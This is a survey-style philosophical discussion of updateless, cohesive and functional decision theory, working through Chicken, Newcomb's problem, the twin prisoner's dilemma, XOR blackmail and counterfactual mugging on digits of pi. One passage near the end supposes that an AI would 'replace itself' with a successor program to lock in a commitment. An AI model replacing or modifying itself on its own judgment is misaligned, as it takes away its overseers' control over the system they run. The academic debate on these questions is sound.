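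Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) what an updateless agent should do when she thinks of a possibility that her prior left out. They use a game of Chicken, in which two players drive towards each other and each must dare or swerve. The other player moves first, and Alice, the updateless agent, sees that move before making her own. She gets 0 if only the other player swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if neither does.

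A normal opponent predicts Alice's policy perfectly and dares only if she would then swerve. If Alice's policy is to always dare, this opponent swerves and she gets 0. But a "crazy" opponent dares no matter what. If Alice's prior probability that her opponent is crazy is *c*, always daring has an expected value of −10*c*. Swerving if the other player dares is worth −1, so she should adopt that policy if *c* is above 0.1.

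Suppose Alice has never considered that an opponent might be crazy. She plans to dare, but to her surprise the other player dares, and she realises that her opponent might be crazy. If she is what Macé and colleagues call "closed-minded", she sticks to her plan and dares. If she is "open-minded", she asks what prior she should have had at the start had she considered this possibility, and follows the policy that ranks highest under that prior. With a revised prior of one half, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

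When an open-minded agent changes her prior to include a new possibility, she is not updating, because she still ignores what she has seen when she ranks her policies. Suppose Alice decides that she should have given crazy opponents a prior of only 5%. Always daring is then worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she dares. But a normal opponent who predicted this would have swerved, so her opponent, who did not swerve, must be crazy, and she will get −10.

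An open-minded Alice can be exploited. If a normal opponent knows that seeing him dare will make Alice think of crazy opponents and swerve, he can dare in order to give her the idea. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always avoid such exploitation and also always follow the policy that is best by the revised prior. They consider a rule that makes Alice keep her old policy whenever changing it would let her be exploited, but they think it puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. With a revised prior of one half, this rule would make her choose a policy worth −5 over one worth −1.

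Meacham doesn't discuss new possibilities in his account of cohesive theory, but his third reading leaves room for them. In an online discussion of the open-minded proposal, one of its authors made this connection. We can take the ur-prior to be the one that the agent would or should have had if she had been aware of more possibilities. The ur-prior then changes when she thinks of a new possibility, and the ranking of her strategies may change with it.

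This doesn't tell her what the new prior should be. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is that she should keep the ratios between her credences in the possibilities she had already thought of. If she thought rain twice as likely as snow before she thought of hail, she should still think so afterwards. But as Macé and colleagues report, critics point out that the new possibility may itself be relevant to how the old ones compare. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) takes the standard arguments for how we should respond to evidence and applies them to new possibilities. The arguments all support the same norms for evidence, but they support several different norms for new possibilities, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. An open-minded agent may therefore have considerable freedom in choosing her revised prior, and Alice's choice depends on whether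 that prior gives crazy opponents more than 10%.

### Agents stuck with a bad prior

Even an agent who has thought of every possibility may give some of them the wrong weight. Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that this error is much more dangerous for an updateless agent than for an ordinary Bayesian. He expects ordinary Bayesians with different but reasonable priors to agree eventually as they update on evidence. An updateless agent never replaces the prior that ranks her policies, so she may follow a bad policy forever.

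The danger depends on how far back her standpoint lies. In a week of conversations at a conference, Wyeth found that updateless decision theorists disagreed about how far back it should be. In the strongest version, the agent honours every commitment she would have made even before she existed, in case someone examined her code when deciding whether to create her. But at that point she would know only what pure reason could tell her about the universe. At a later standpoint she would already know some basic facts, but Wyeth asks why she shouldn't simply make her commitments then. He answers that she can't think through every possible commitment at once, so she needs to be able to make some retroactively.

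Demski makes a similar complaint in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, with an example he calls Lizard World. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance that she will be on Earth, where Omega will offer her the usual deal, and a 50% chance that she will be among lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to act like an updating agent. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, she should refuse to pay Omega, even if she is on Earth and can see that there are no such lizards. If her prior for Lizard World were only 1%, a reward of more than $490,050 would have the same effect.

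People who say that UDT recommends paying Omega are assuming that nothing else in the agent's prior interferes. Demski thinks this is a large assumption, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn about many possible worlds, and a broad prior will contain many strange worlds.

One of several replies in the comments under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* is that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem. Someone who assigns a high prior probability to a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples will never eat an apple, and the remedy is to have a better prior. Demski answers that UDT has this problem and another of its own that is harder to solve. In the lizard case, no amount of evidence about where she is will change the agent's policy.

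Another reply is that the strange worlds may cancel out, because for every world that rewards some behaviour there may be another that punishes it. Demski concedes that he overstated the problem. He still expects that, unless someone has designed the prior to avoid it, strange worlds will influence the agent in many situations more than what she knows about her own world.

A defender could also point out that an updateless agent can adopt the policy of acting like an updating agent, and will do so if that policy scores best. But she scores policies using her prior. A comment under *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* makes this point about whether an updateless agent can do badly in a predictable way. Her policy can't look bad by her own prior, since she used that prior to choose it, but it can look bad to anyone with a better one. If Dai is right that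 the weights express what the agent cares about, the defender can deny that any prior is better than another. An agent who refuses to pay because of the lizards is then looking after a world that matters to her. The defender must then accept that a programmer who writes in the wrong weights has given the agent the wrong values.

Wyeth suggests that someone might construct a prior that makes almost every commitment look bad until the agent has become intelligent. He also considers having the agent choose her policies evidentially, using everything she currently knows, and commit only from then on. He admits that she might still commit too early, when she knows almost nothing.

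Demski explores a compromise in which the agent updates the prior that ranks her policies, but only after a delay. For example, she might always use her credences from a year ago. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An agent with a fixed prior pays every week forever, whereas this agent pays for about a year and then stops. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires such a delay, and some commenters see nothing wrong with paying forever.

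His main argument for changing the prior is that we don't know which prior is correct. He imagines that we are designing an AI and have narrowed the choice of prior to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. We would want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and then use that one. A commenter replies that ordinary UDT can already do this if we combine the two candidates into one prior, because the policy of finding out first will then score best.

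Demski answers with an example in which an AI gives even odds to two hypotheses, that people value rainbows and that they value puppies, and will find out which is true. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing. Making whatever people turn out to value is worth 95 on average, and always making rainbows is worth 50, so the AI chooses the first policy, as the commenter says.

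But suppose under each hypothesis people also care, just as much, about what the AI would make if the other hypothesis were true. Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while making whatever people turn out to value is still worth 95. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Demski thinks the same thing can happen with two candidate priors, since a possible world may depend on what the agent does in other worlds, as Lizard World does.

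Meacham's second formula has something close to the feature Demski wants, although neither makes the connection. If we read each icᵢ as a candidate for the correct ur-prior, the agent weights the candidates by her current credences. The more confident she becomes that a candidate is correct, the more it counts in the ranking. She can still pay Omega, as long as she doesn't treat the coin toss as evidence about which ur-prior is correct. However, if the correct ur-prior gives enough weight to Lizard World, she will refuse to pay even after she identifies that ur-prior.

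## What is taken to depend on the choice

Two agents with the same prior can still rank their policies differently, because they can differ on what else would change if they followed another policy. In evidential cohesive theory, anything correlated with an agent's strategy under her ur-prior may change, whatever explains the correlation. In causal cohesive theory, only what her strategy would influence may change. In UDT, she supposes that her algorithm has a certain output, and everything that computes or mirrors the algorithm changes with it.

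Yudkowsky and Soares call a similar relation "subjunctive dependence". They count causal dependence as a special case, but mere correlation is not enough. A falling barometer is correlated with a storm, but it neither causes the storm nor computes anything that the storm computes. Their two calculators presumably had a common designer, but subjunctive dependence does not require a common cause. We can imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory. If a member of one species works out what the theory recommends in some problem, she has also worked out what it recommends to the other species.

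*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes evidential, causal and functional decision theory as three ways of building hypothetical worlds. Under each theory, the agent adds an act to her model of the world, adjusts the model to fit, and works out what would happen. The adjustments are large under evidential theory, minimal under causal theory, and somewhere in between under functional theory. For example, an evidential agent may adjust her beliefs about both a gene correlated with smoking and a predictor who simulates her, a functional agent only about the predictor, and a causal agent about neither.

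### Kollin's translation

Sylvester Kollin, who co-proposed open-minded updatelessness, told Dai in an online discussion that he thinks the evidential version of cohesive theory is basically "updateless EDT" (evidential decision theory without updating) and the causal version is basically "updateless CDT". To get something like functional decision theory, or a causal form of UDT, he would build cohesive theory on Wolfgang Spohn's account of causal decision theory.

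Dai agreed that Meacham's theory seems equivalent to updateless EDT or CDT, but said it lacks UDT's view of the agent as an algorithm whose output is a matter of logic. He skimmed Spohn's paper and didn't see this view there either. He also pointed out that UDT as he first described it was evidential. He had leaned towards an evidential approach and Yudkowsky towards a causal one, though Dai now says he doesn't know what to think.

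If Dai is right, the theories differ both in what the agent supposes and in how she supposes it:

| What the agent supposes | By conditioning | Causally |
|---|---|---|
| That she follows a strategy | Evidential cohesive theory | Causal cohesive theory |
| That her algorithm has certain outputs | UDT as Dai first described it | Roughly, functional decision theory |

### Spohn's common cause

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. He had been an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976, but the reply that the predictor rewards irrationality had come to sound self-pitying to him.

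His argument depends on separating a decision from the act that carries it out. The decision is a state of mind, a combination of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention, and it causes the act. In the usual causal picture of Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction both affect the payoff but neither affects the other, so the agent should take both boxes. Ellery Eells added an earlier factor that influences both the prediction and the decision, which would explain why the predictor is so reliable. The agent should still take both boxes here, because she knows her own state of mind and learns nothing more about the earlier factor from her act.

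Spohn suggests instead that the decision causes both the prediction and the act. If the agent decides early enough to take one box, her decision leads the predictor to fill box B, and she later carries out that decision when she stands in front of the boxes. If we simplify the causal diagram by leaving out the decision, an arrow runs from the act back to the earlier prediction. This arrow represents the omitted common cause, not backward causation.

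Spohn thinks the idea is easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't intend to. He replies that if you make the decision before midnight, it causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. To count as having decided, you must refuse to reconsider at noon.

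The agent in Newcomb's problem may not hear about the game until she is in front of the boxes. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers this commitment when she deliberates. Similarly, you probably believed that there were no polar bears in Africa long before anyone asked you. Spohn admits that this answer may be the weak part of his account.

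It also limits how closely a cohesive theory built on his account can match functional decision theory. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, her decision cannot have caused it, however long she has been committed, so the theory would recommend taking both boxes. Functional decision theory would recommend taking one if the predictor had worked out what the agent's algorithm would return. Neither Spohn nor Kollin discusses this case, but the difference follows from making the prediction depend on a mental event, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares make it depend on a mathematical function.

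Roland Poellinger's reply to Spohn, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, also arrives at one-boxing, but does so by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model. This may be closer to what Dai found missing, because the link between act and prediction no longer has to be causal.

### Dorothea and Theodora

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, causal cohesive theory differs from the other two theories even though nobody makes a prediction. Cooper and colleagues describe identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by refusing to testify or defect by testifying. In the simplest version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and her twin gets 0. Each twin cares only about her own payoff.

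Let *c* be Dorothea's ur-prior credence that Theodora will make the same choice as Dorothea, whichever strategy Dorothea follows. Cooperating is then worth 3*c*, and defecting is worth 2*c* + 5(1 − *c*) = 5 − 3*c*. Evidential cohesive theory therefore recommends cooperating if *c* is above 5/6. If *c* is 99%, cooperating is worth 2.97 and defecting is worth 2.03.

Causal cohesive theory recommends defecting, because Dorothea gets 2 more by defecting whatever Theodora does. In the cases where a predictor examined the agent, committing before the examination made the causal version agree with the evidential one, but Theodora doesn't examine anyone. Dorothea's imagined commitment could influence both twins only if it came before the twins' egg split.

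A cohesive theory built on Spohn's account may also have trouble here. If only a shared past links the twins' decisions, the picture looks like Eells's, and Dorothea should defect. But Spohn argues in *Dependency Equilibria* that mutual cooperation can be rational even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

UDT again recommends cooperating if the twins run the same algorithm on the same input. A commenter under *On Functional Decision Theory* mentions that the philosopher John Leslie described this kind of link between choices in 1991. If you have a perfect clone and kill a bird with a stone, you ensure that your clone kills one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causation".

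If Dorothea wears red shoes and Theodora wears blue ones, their inputs differ, so UDT1.1 can choose a map on which the twin in red defects and the twin in blue cooperates. If the algorithm's utility function counts only Dorothea's payoff, this map is the best one, with a value of 5. Theodora runs the same algorithm with the same utility function, so she cooperates even though this lowers her own payoff. If each twin's utility function instead counts only her own payoff, the twins have different preferences, and Dai thought UDT1.1 had no simple answer for such agents. UDT therefore does not guarantee cooperation between selfish twins who can tell themselves apart.

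### Whose utilities a global plan should use

The same problem affects Meacham's extension of cohesive theory to several agents. The value of a global comprehensive strategy (*GCS*), his name for a plan that covers every possible agent, is

GCoEU(*GCS*) = Σ cr(oupᵢ) × [Σ oupᵢ(*w* : *GCS*) × u(*w*)]

Each oupᵢ is a candidate for the objective ur-prior. Each agent should find the global strategy with the highest value and do her part in it. But the formula contains a single utility function u, and Meacham doesn't say whose it is. In the twins' case there are four plans to compare:

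| Dorothea | Theodora | Dorothea's utility | Theodora's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If Dorothea uses her own utilities, the best plan is for her to defect and Theodora to cooperate. If Theodora uses hers, the best plan is the reverse. Each does her own part in the plan she ranks highest, so both defect and get 2.

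Meacham doesn't apply the formula to this case, but it implies that two selfish agents can do worse with the global theory than with the ordinary evidential version. The ordinary version has them cooperate if they are similar enough, because it lets Theodora's choice vary with Dorothea's. A global plan specifies what both of them do, so their similarity no longer matters.

The formula does recommend cooperation if u is the sum of the twins' utilities, or if we consider only plans that assign both twins the same act. An objective ur-prior spares Meacham from choosing whose beliefs to use, but he would also need utilities that the agents share.

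### A gene that works through desire

Greene thinks evidential cohesive theory wrongly tells people not to smoke when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Whether he is right depends on how the gene leads people to smoke.

Suppose the gene leads people to smoke only by making smoking enjoyable. Meacham's strategies take the agent's credences and utilities as input, so the gene affects which decision problem she faces but not what she would do in any given problem. Her strategy then provides no evidence about the gene under the ur-prior, at least if we take a strategy to include what she would do in problems she never faces.

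To see what follows, suppose that half of all people carry the gene. Their risk of cancer is 80% and everyone else's is 20%. Carriers get 1 from smoking, non-carriers get nothing from it, and cancer costs 10. Suppose also that the agent's initial utilities already give weight to enjoyment. The two strategies that matter are then worth:

- Smoke if you would enjoy it: 0.5 × (1 − 8) + 0.5 × (−2) = −4.5
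- Never smoke: 0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × (−2) = −5

Evidential cohesive theory therefore recommends smoking to people who would enjoy it. Eells's point about self-knowledge can similarly support smoking for an updating evidential agent. If she already knows that she wants to smoke, smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes.

But suppose carriers are more likely to smoke than non-carriers with the same credences, utilities and options. A strategy of smoking is then evidence of the gene. If that evidence is as strong as smoking was in the textbook example, the theory recommends abstaining, as updating evidential theory did there. Greene's objection succeeds in this version of the case, though it would be strange for a gene to change what people do without changing what they believe or want.

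Functional decision theory recommends smoking in both versions, since a statistical link between the gene and the act is not enough for subjunctive dependence. UDT also recommends smoking in the first version. In the second, an evidential form of UDT might not, because an agent who thinks the gene shaped her algorithm might treat the algorithm's output as evidence about the gene. But if she can read her own source code, she can check it directly for signs of the gene, and she may then learn nothing new from the output.

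Spohn discusses a further variant, in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. He thinks the agent should not smoke, because if she is rational she will not have the desire. According to cohesive theory, she should smoke if the desire is part of the problem she faces, because the desire has already done its harm and abstaining would only deprive her of the pleasure. Spohn counts the desire as part of the decision, so he thinks reason can correct it, whereas Meacham's strategies take the agent's desires as given.

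### A letter about termites

An evidential cohesive agent also ignores some correlations that an updating evidential agent acts on. In XOR blackmail, there is a 1% chance that an agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether it does. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either the house has termites or she would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. The letter explains all this.

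An updating evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because conditional on paying she has no termites and loses only $1,000, whereas conditional on refusing she has termites and loses $1,000,000. An updating causal agent refuses, because paying can't get rid of termites.

If we rank policies before any letter arrives, refusing is better:

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected value |
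|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter: −$1,000,000 | Letter: −$1,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter: −$1,000,000 | No letter: $0 | −$10,000 |

Evidential cohesive theory therefore recommends refusing. People who would pay have termites exactly as often as people who would refuse. But among people who have received a letter, all the refusers have termites and none of the payers do, because the predictor chose whom to write to. An updating evidential agent takes this correlation as a reason to pay. The cohesive agent doesn't, because she ranks her policies by an ur-prior that isn't conditioned on the letter.

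UDT gives the same figures, provided the agent's mathematical intuition links her output to the letter but not to the termites. Causal cohesive theory also recommends refusing, whether or not imaging on a strategy changes the prediction. The policy-ranking theories therefore agree with one another in this case and disagree with updating evidential theory.

### Causal theory with simulations

So far, causal theorists have had to accept lower payoffs or imagine earlier commitments. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal agent could instead reach the best policy through her beliefs about where she is. They rank policies evidentially, so they are trying to justify causally the kind of policy that evidential cohesive theory recommends. This is easy in Newcomb's problem if the agent thinks she may well be the predictor's simulation.

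Spohn's account and functional decision theory both hold that the agent's choice determines her act and the prediction, but on the simulation view she controls only one of them. Which one depends on whether she is in the simulation, and she doesn't know whether she is.

Cooper and colleagues test the idea on a harder version of the twins' case. Theodora chooses twice, under a drug that prevents new memories, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can leave her choice to chance. If she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time she wakes with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. The formula would be the same if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. The two awakenings would then involve six simulated Dorotheas in addition to the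 real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one.

A causal agent can consistently follow a policy if, expecting to follow it, she sees no better act. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. Here there are three, and the expected values follow from the payoffs:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected value beforehand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

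The last is the best policy of all, and 0.36 is the worst. Never cooperating is ratifiable because, if all the other simulated Dorotheas defect, one who cooperates can't change the majority. Believing that she may be a simulation therefore allows Dorothea to follow the best policy but doesn't require her to choose it over the others.

The general result has the same limitation. Under the conditions Cooper and colleagues set out, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no slight shift towards any act would begin to raise its expected value, as assessed beforehand. The best policies always pass this test, but policies that are not the best can pass it too.

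In another version, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora cooperates on both awakenings as often as the drugged Dorothea cooperates. Dorothea's best policy is to always try to cooperate, which is worth 2.9, compared with 2.1 for never trying. The formula for each awakening now contains a square root, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. But if Dorothea approximates it with enough simulations, cooperating becomes the only ratifiable policy.

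Cooper and colleagues also have a method that needs no simulations, in which Dorothea gives probability 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being Theodora at one of her two awakenings. By cooperating, she loses 2 if she is herself and gains 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 on average if she is Theodora, so her expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

These beliefs are hard to accept if Dorothea can see that her shoes are red and knows that Theodora's are blue, because she then has ordinary evidence that she is not Theodora. Cooper and colleagues let her give some credence to being Theodora anyway, partly because a causal agent may otherwise miss the best policy. They acknowledge that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. Someone who doesn't already want causal theory to recommend cooperation has little reason to adopt such beliefs.

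Their results also require that the other agents' behaviour varies continuously with the agent's policy. This excludes a predictor who fills box B only for people who are certain to one-box, since the slightest chance of two-boxing would then lose the million. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with such jumps, a causal agent cannot be led to the best policy by any reasonable beliefs about her location. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that she gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise. They also show that they cannot drop their assumption that each random choice is independent of the others.

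### Supposing something impossible

UDT and functional decision theory have a problem that neither version of cohesive theory shares. Suppose Dorothea's decision function returns "cooperate" for a certain input. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is logically necessary. There is no possible world in which the same function returns "defect" for that input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 doesn't equal 7336. To evaluate defecting, Dorothea therefore has to suppose something impossible.

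Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, sets out three worries about this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and work out what follows until they reach a contradiction. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if functional decision theory in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies that box B is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square.

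Schwarz also worries that the agent's credences would stop obeying the laws of probability. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic while making the supposition, but arithmetic may entail that the supposition is false. She would then be certain of some claims without being certain of what follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt James Joyce's theorem, which derives causal decision theory from simpler rules about preference. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that supposing an act leaves the agent's credences coherent.

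He also asks what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose the theory returns B for one problem and B′ for another. When she supposes that it returns A for the first, does it still return B′ for the second? If not, she might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. UDT1.1 avoids this question because the agent supposes a complete map, but she still has to suppose that her algorithm implements a map that it does not implement.

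Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have the agent suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. That could easily have been true, even if she is a different kind of agent. Meacham's formula already works this way, because which strategy an agent follows is an ordinary contingent matter. But the supposition is only about her, and it affects a twin or a predictor only if the ur-prior correlates them with her or her strategy influences them. A cohesive theorist therefore still has to choose between conditioning and imaging.

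### Replies to Schwarz

One possible reply is that every decision theory involves supposing things that are false. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* argues that we can't build a satisfactory theory if we dismiss questions about these suppositions as too philosophical, because an agent who compares options has to imagine worlds that differ from the real one. That is a good answer to someone who distrusts counterfactuals in general, but Schwarz objects only to supposing impossible things, and a causal agent who imagines taking one box doesn't obviously do that.

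Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a causal agent imagines her physical act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that he would have thought she imagines a world where her decision function returns "one box". He adds that no leading version of causal theory requires anything impossible of her.

In the comments, someone argues that Schwarz's own examples are impossible too. If a blackmailer never makes a mistake, he will never blackmail a person who would refuse to pay, so the situation in which refusing ruins her can't arise. The commenter quotes Soares as saying that the whole point of a decision algorithm is to make it contradictory for the algorithm to return a bad choice. Schwarz answers that he meant reliable predictors, not infallible ones, so his examples are possible.

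Schwarz's main example of where logical dependence can lead is a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he greatly values existing, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them. A man who followed causal decision theory would not have children and would be happier. One commenter replies that the story involves an infinite regress, because the grandfather and every ancestor before him must have reasoned the same way. Schwarz says that if the father's choice is only probably the same, he sees no sense in which functional agents do better. Evidential cohesive decision theory could also recommend having children if the man's ur-prior treated his strategy as strong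 enough evidence of his father's.

Another reply, which a commenter quotes from a LessWrong user, is that a person facing blackmail can't be sure she is real. She might be a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's reasoning, and if she refuses to pay, she very likely is. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The simulation argument gives this reply much more support if the blackmailer actually runs a simulation than if he only makes an educated guess.

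Yudkowsky and Soares also defend functional theory by claiming that it does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem. A problem is fair, roughly, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she would behave in that problem. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, evidential theory will often do better than functional theory. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. We need to know which kind of dependence matters before we can say which problems are fair, so we can't use success in fair problems to decide which kind matters.

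According to Soares, Dai prefers to use conditional probabilities over logical facts. The agent asks what else would probably be true if her algorithm turned out to return "defect", as a mathematician might ask what would follow if an open conjecture turned out to be false. She doesn't have to imagine arithmetic being different, but she can use this approach only while she is unsure what her algorithm returns.

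## Uncertainty about logic and mathematics

An agent who is unsure what her algorithm returns is unsure about a mathematical fact, because her code and input alone determine the output. UDT requires this kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty. Cohesive decision theory, as Meacham states it, does not allow for it. As a result, the two theories can disagree about counterfactual mugging if Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin toss.

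### Why an ur-prior knows every digit of pi

Meacham assumes that an agent's credences form a probability function over a space of possibilities. The agent's credence in a proposition is the total weight of the possibilities where it is true, and the weights of all the possibilities sum to 1. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so she must give it credence 1. She must do the same for mathematical truths if they hold in every possibility, as philosophers usually assume. The 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, so she must then be certain that it is 8 even if she has never calculated it.

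This is the assumption of logical omniscience, and it applies to the ur-prior too. An agent with no evidence knows every theorem, even though she has no idea what is in box B. This consequence follows from Meacham's first condition on agents, but he doesn't discuss it.

UDT can't make the same assumption. Suppose S returns "one box" for input X. An omniscient agent would give probability 0 to S returning "both boxes", so she couldn't work out what would probably be true if it did. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent doesn't know what she does in every possible world, because the purpose of the calculation is to find out. She does know something about it, just as you know you are unlikely to walk into a wall. Her mathematical intuition has to turn this partial knowledge into probabilities.

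### Omega and the 10,000th digit

Nesov's follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. An even digit counts as the losing side and an odd digit as the winning side. Omega tells the agent that the digit is 8, so it asks for the usual $100.

Suppose the agent has checked the digit herself and knows that Omega is right. As before, paying is worth $10,000 − $10,100 × *r*, where *r* is now the probability of an even digit according to whatever ranks her policies:

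| What ranks the policies | *r* | Value of paying | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient ur-prior (cohesive theory) | 1 | −$100 | Refuse |
| Mathematical intuition that has computed the digit (UDT) | 1 | −$100 | Refuse |
| Mathematical beliefs fixed before the computation (UDT) | 0.5 | $4,950 | Pay |
| Her present opinion of the ur-prior (Meacham's second formula) | 1 | −$100 | Refuse |

Demski reached the verdict in the third row in 2017. The other verdicts, and all the figures, are derived here from the definitions.

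With an ordinary coin, cohesive theory recommends paying because the ur-prior leaves open how the coin will land, but the ur-prior doesn't leave open any digit of pi. There is no possible world where the 10,000th digit of pi is odd, so there is none where the agent collects the $10,000, whether we condition on her strategy or image on it.

Meacham's second formula averages over the ur-priors that the agent thinks may be the right one. Before she checks the digit, she might give even odds to an ur-prior that is certain of "even" and one that is certain of "odd". Paying is then worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, so the formula advises her to pay until she does the calculation and to refuse afterwards. With a tossed coin, seeing the result needn't tell her anything about the ur-prior. But if she knows that the ur-prior is omniscient, she can't learn the digit without also learning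 what the ur-prior says about it. (To get this result we have to relax Meacham's conditions. Strictly, her current credences are omniscient too, and a function that is certain of "odd" isn't a probability function over possible worlds.)

Cohesive theory has a stranger problem when the digit is odd. The 10,001st digit is 5, so if Omega offers the same deal on that digit, the agent should get $10,000 if she would have paid had it been even. But a comprehensive strategy assigns acts to decision problems, which include the agent's credences, and no probability function assigns probability 1 to this digit being even. Her strategy therefore assigns no act to the situation that determines whether Omega pays her.

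A commenter under Nesov's post suggests a version that avoids this problem, in which Omega predicts what the agent would do if someone *told* her that the digit was even. That question has a definite answer because people can be told false things. In this version, an omniscient cohesive agent collects every reward and never pays. She should pay if told that the 10,001st digit is even, since she knows it isn't and the policy will never cost her anything. She should refuse if told the same about the 10,000th.

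### Nesov's surgery

An ordinary agent might try something similar by checking the digit herself and paying only if it is odd. If the digit is even, she refuses and keeps her $100. If it is odd and Omega predicts her by running her code, the code calculates the digit and outputs a decision to pay, so Omega rewards her.

Nesov's Omega finds the step in the agent's code that checks whether the digit is odd, replaces the answer "true" with "false", and runs the altered program. The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent gets nothing. Nesov thinks we already do the same with the coin when we imagine an agent who knows that it landed the other way. He wants to remove the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a logical truth could not have been otherwise.

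Dai suggests in a comment that the agent can pay without giving up this intuition. If Omega alters programs and runs them, she can't tell whether she is the original program or the altered copy. Her calculation may have returned "even" because the digit is even, or because Omega changed the result. So she doesn't know which parity is correct and should act accordingly, even though she is sure that pi could not have been different. Dai thinks UDT1 could be modified to give this answer, but says he hasn't worked out the details.

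Another commenter asks what would happen if Omega used the parity of 0 instead of a digit of pi. To make the same deal, Omega would have to work out how the agent would behave if 0 were odd. The commenter thinks this has no objective answer, so Omega's result would depend on how its code makes the change. Nesov replies that a distant digit of pi enters the agent's reasoning at one identifiable place, whereas the parity of a small number affects almost everything she knows. He accepts that this would make the case of 0 much harder to work out, but sees no difference in principle.

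### Two kinds of updatelessness

"Updateless" therefore covers two commitments: ranking policies without using empirical evidence, such as how a coin landed, and ranking them without using logical evidence, meaning what the agent has worked out by thinking. Cohesive theory with an omniscient ur-prior includes the first commitment but not the second. Dai's definition of UDT doesn't settle whether it includes the second, because he doesn't specify how much the mathematical intuition has already calculated.

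*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for making logical probabilities updateless. An AI has to write a program that will deal with Omega on its behalf. Omega now uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin flip, and the program will be able to compute this digit but the AI can't. Deciding whether the program should pay if Omega asks amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI considers the two equally likely, so it should accept the bet and write a program that pays even after computing the digit. If the AI itself would refuse to pay once it knew the digit, it has a reason to replace itself with something that would pay. To avoid this, it must pay even when the answer looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

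A comment under the post argues that this goes too far. If Omega's "coin" were a trivial falsehood such as 1 ≠ 1, no agent would have wanted to commit to paying, because she would have known it was false before she could consider the commitment. The argument about the successor program works only if the AI can consider the deal before it can compute the digit.

### Logical induction and policy selection

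An agent can ignore her logical evidence only if she knows how likely a mathematical claim looked before she worked it out. A MIRI workshop discussed this problem in September 2013. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* starts from the idea that an agent too "stupid" to compute the digit should pay.

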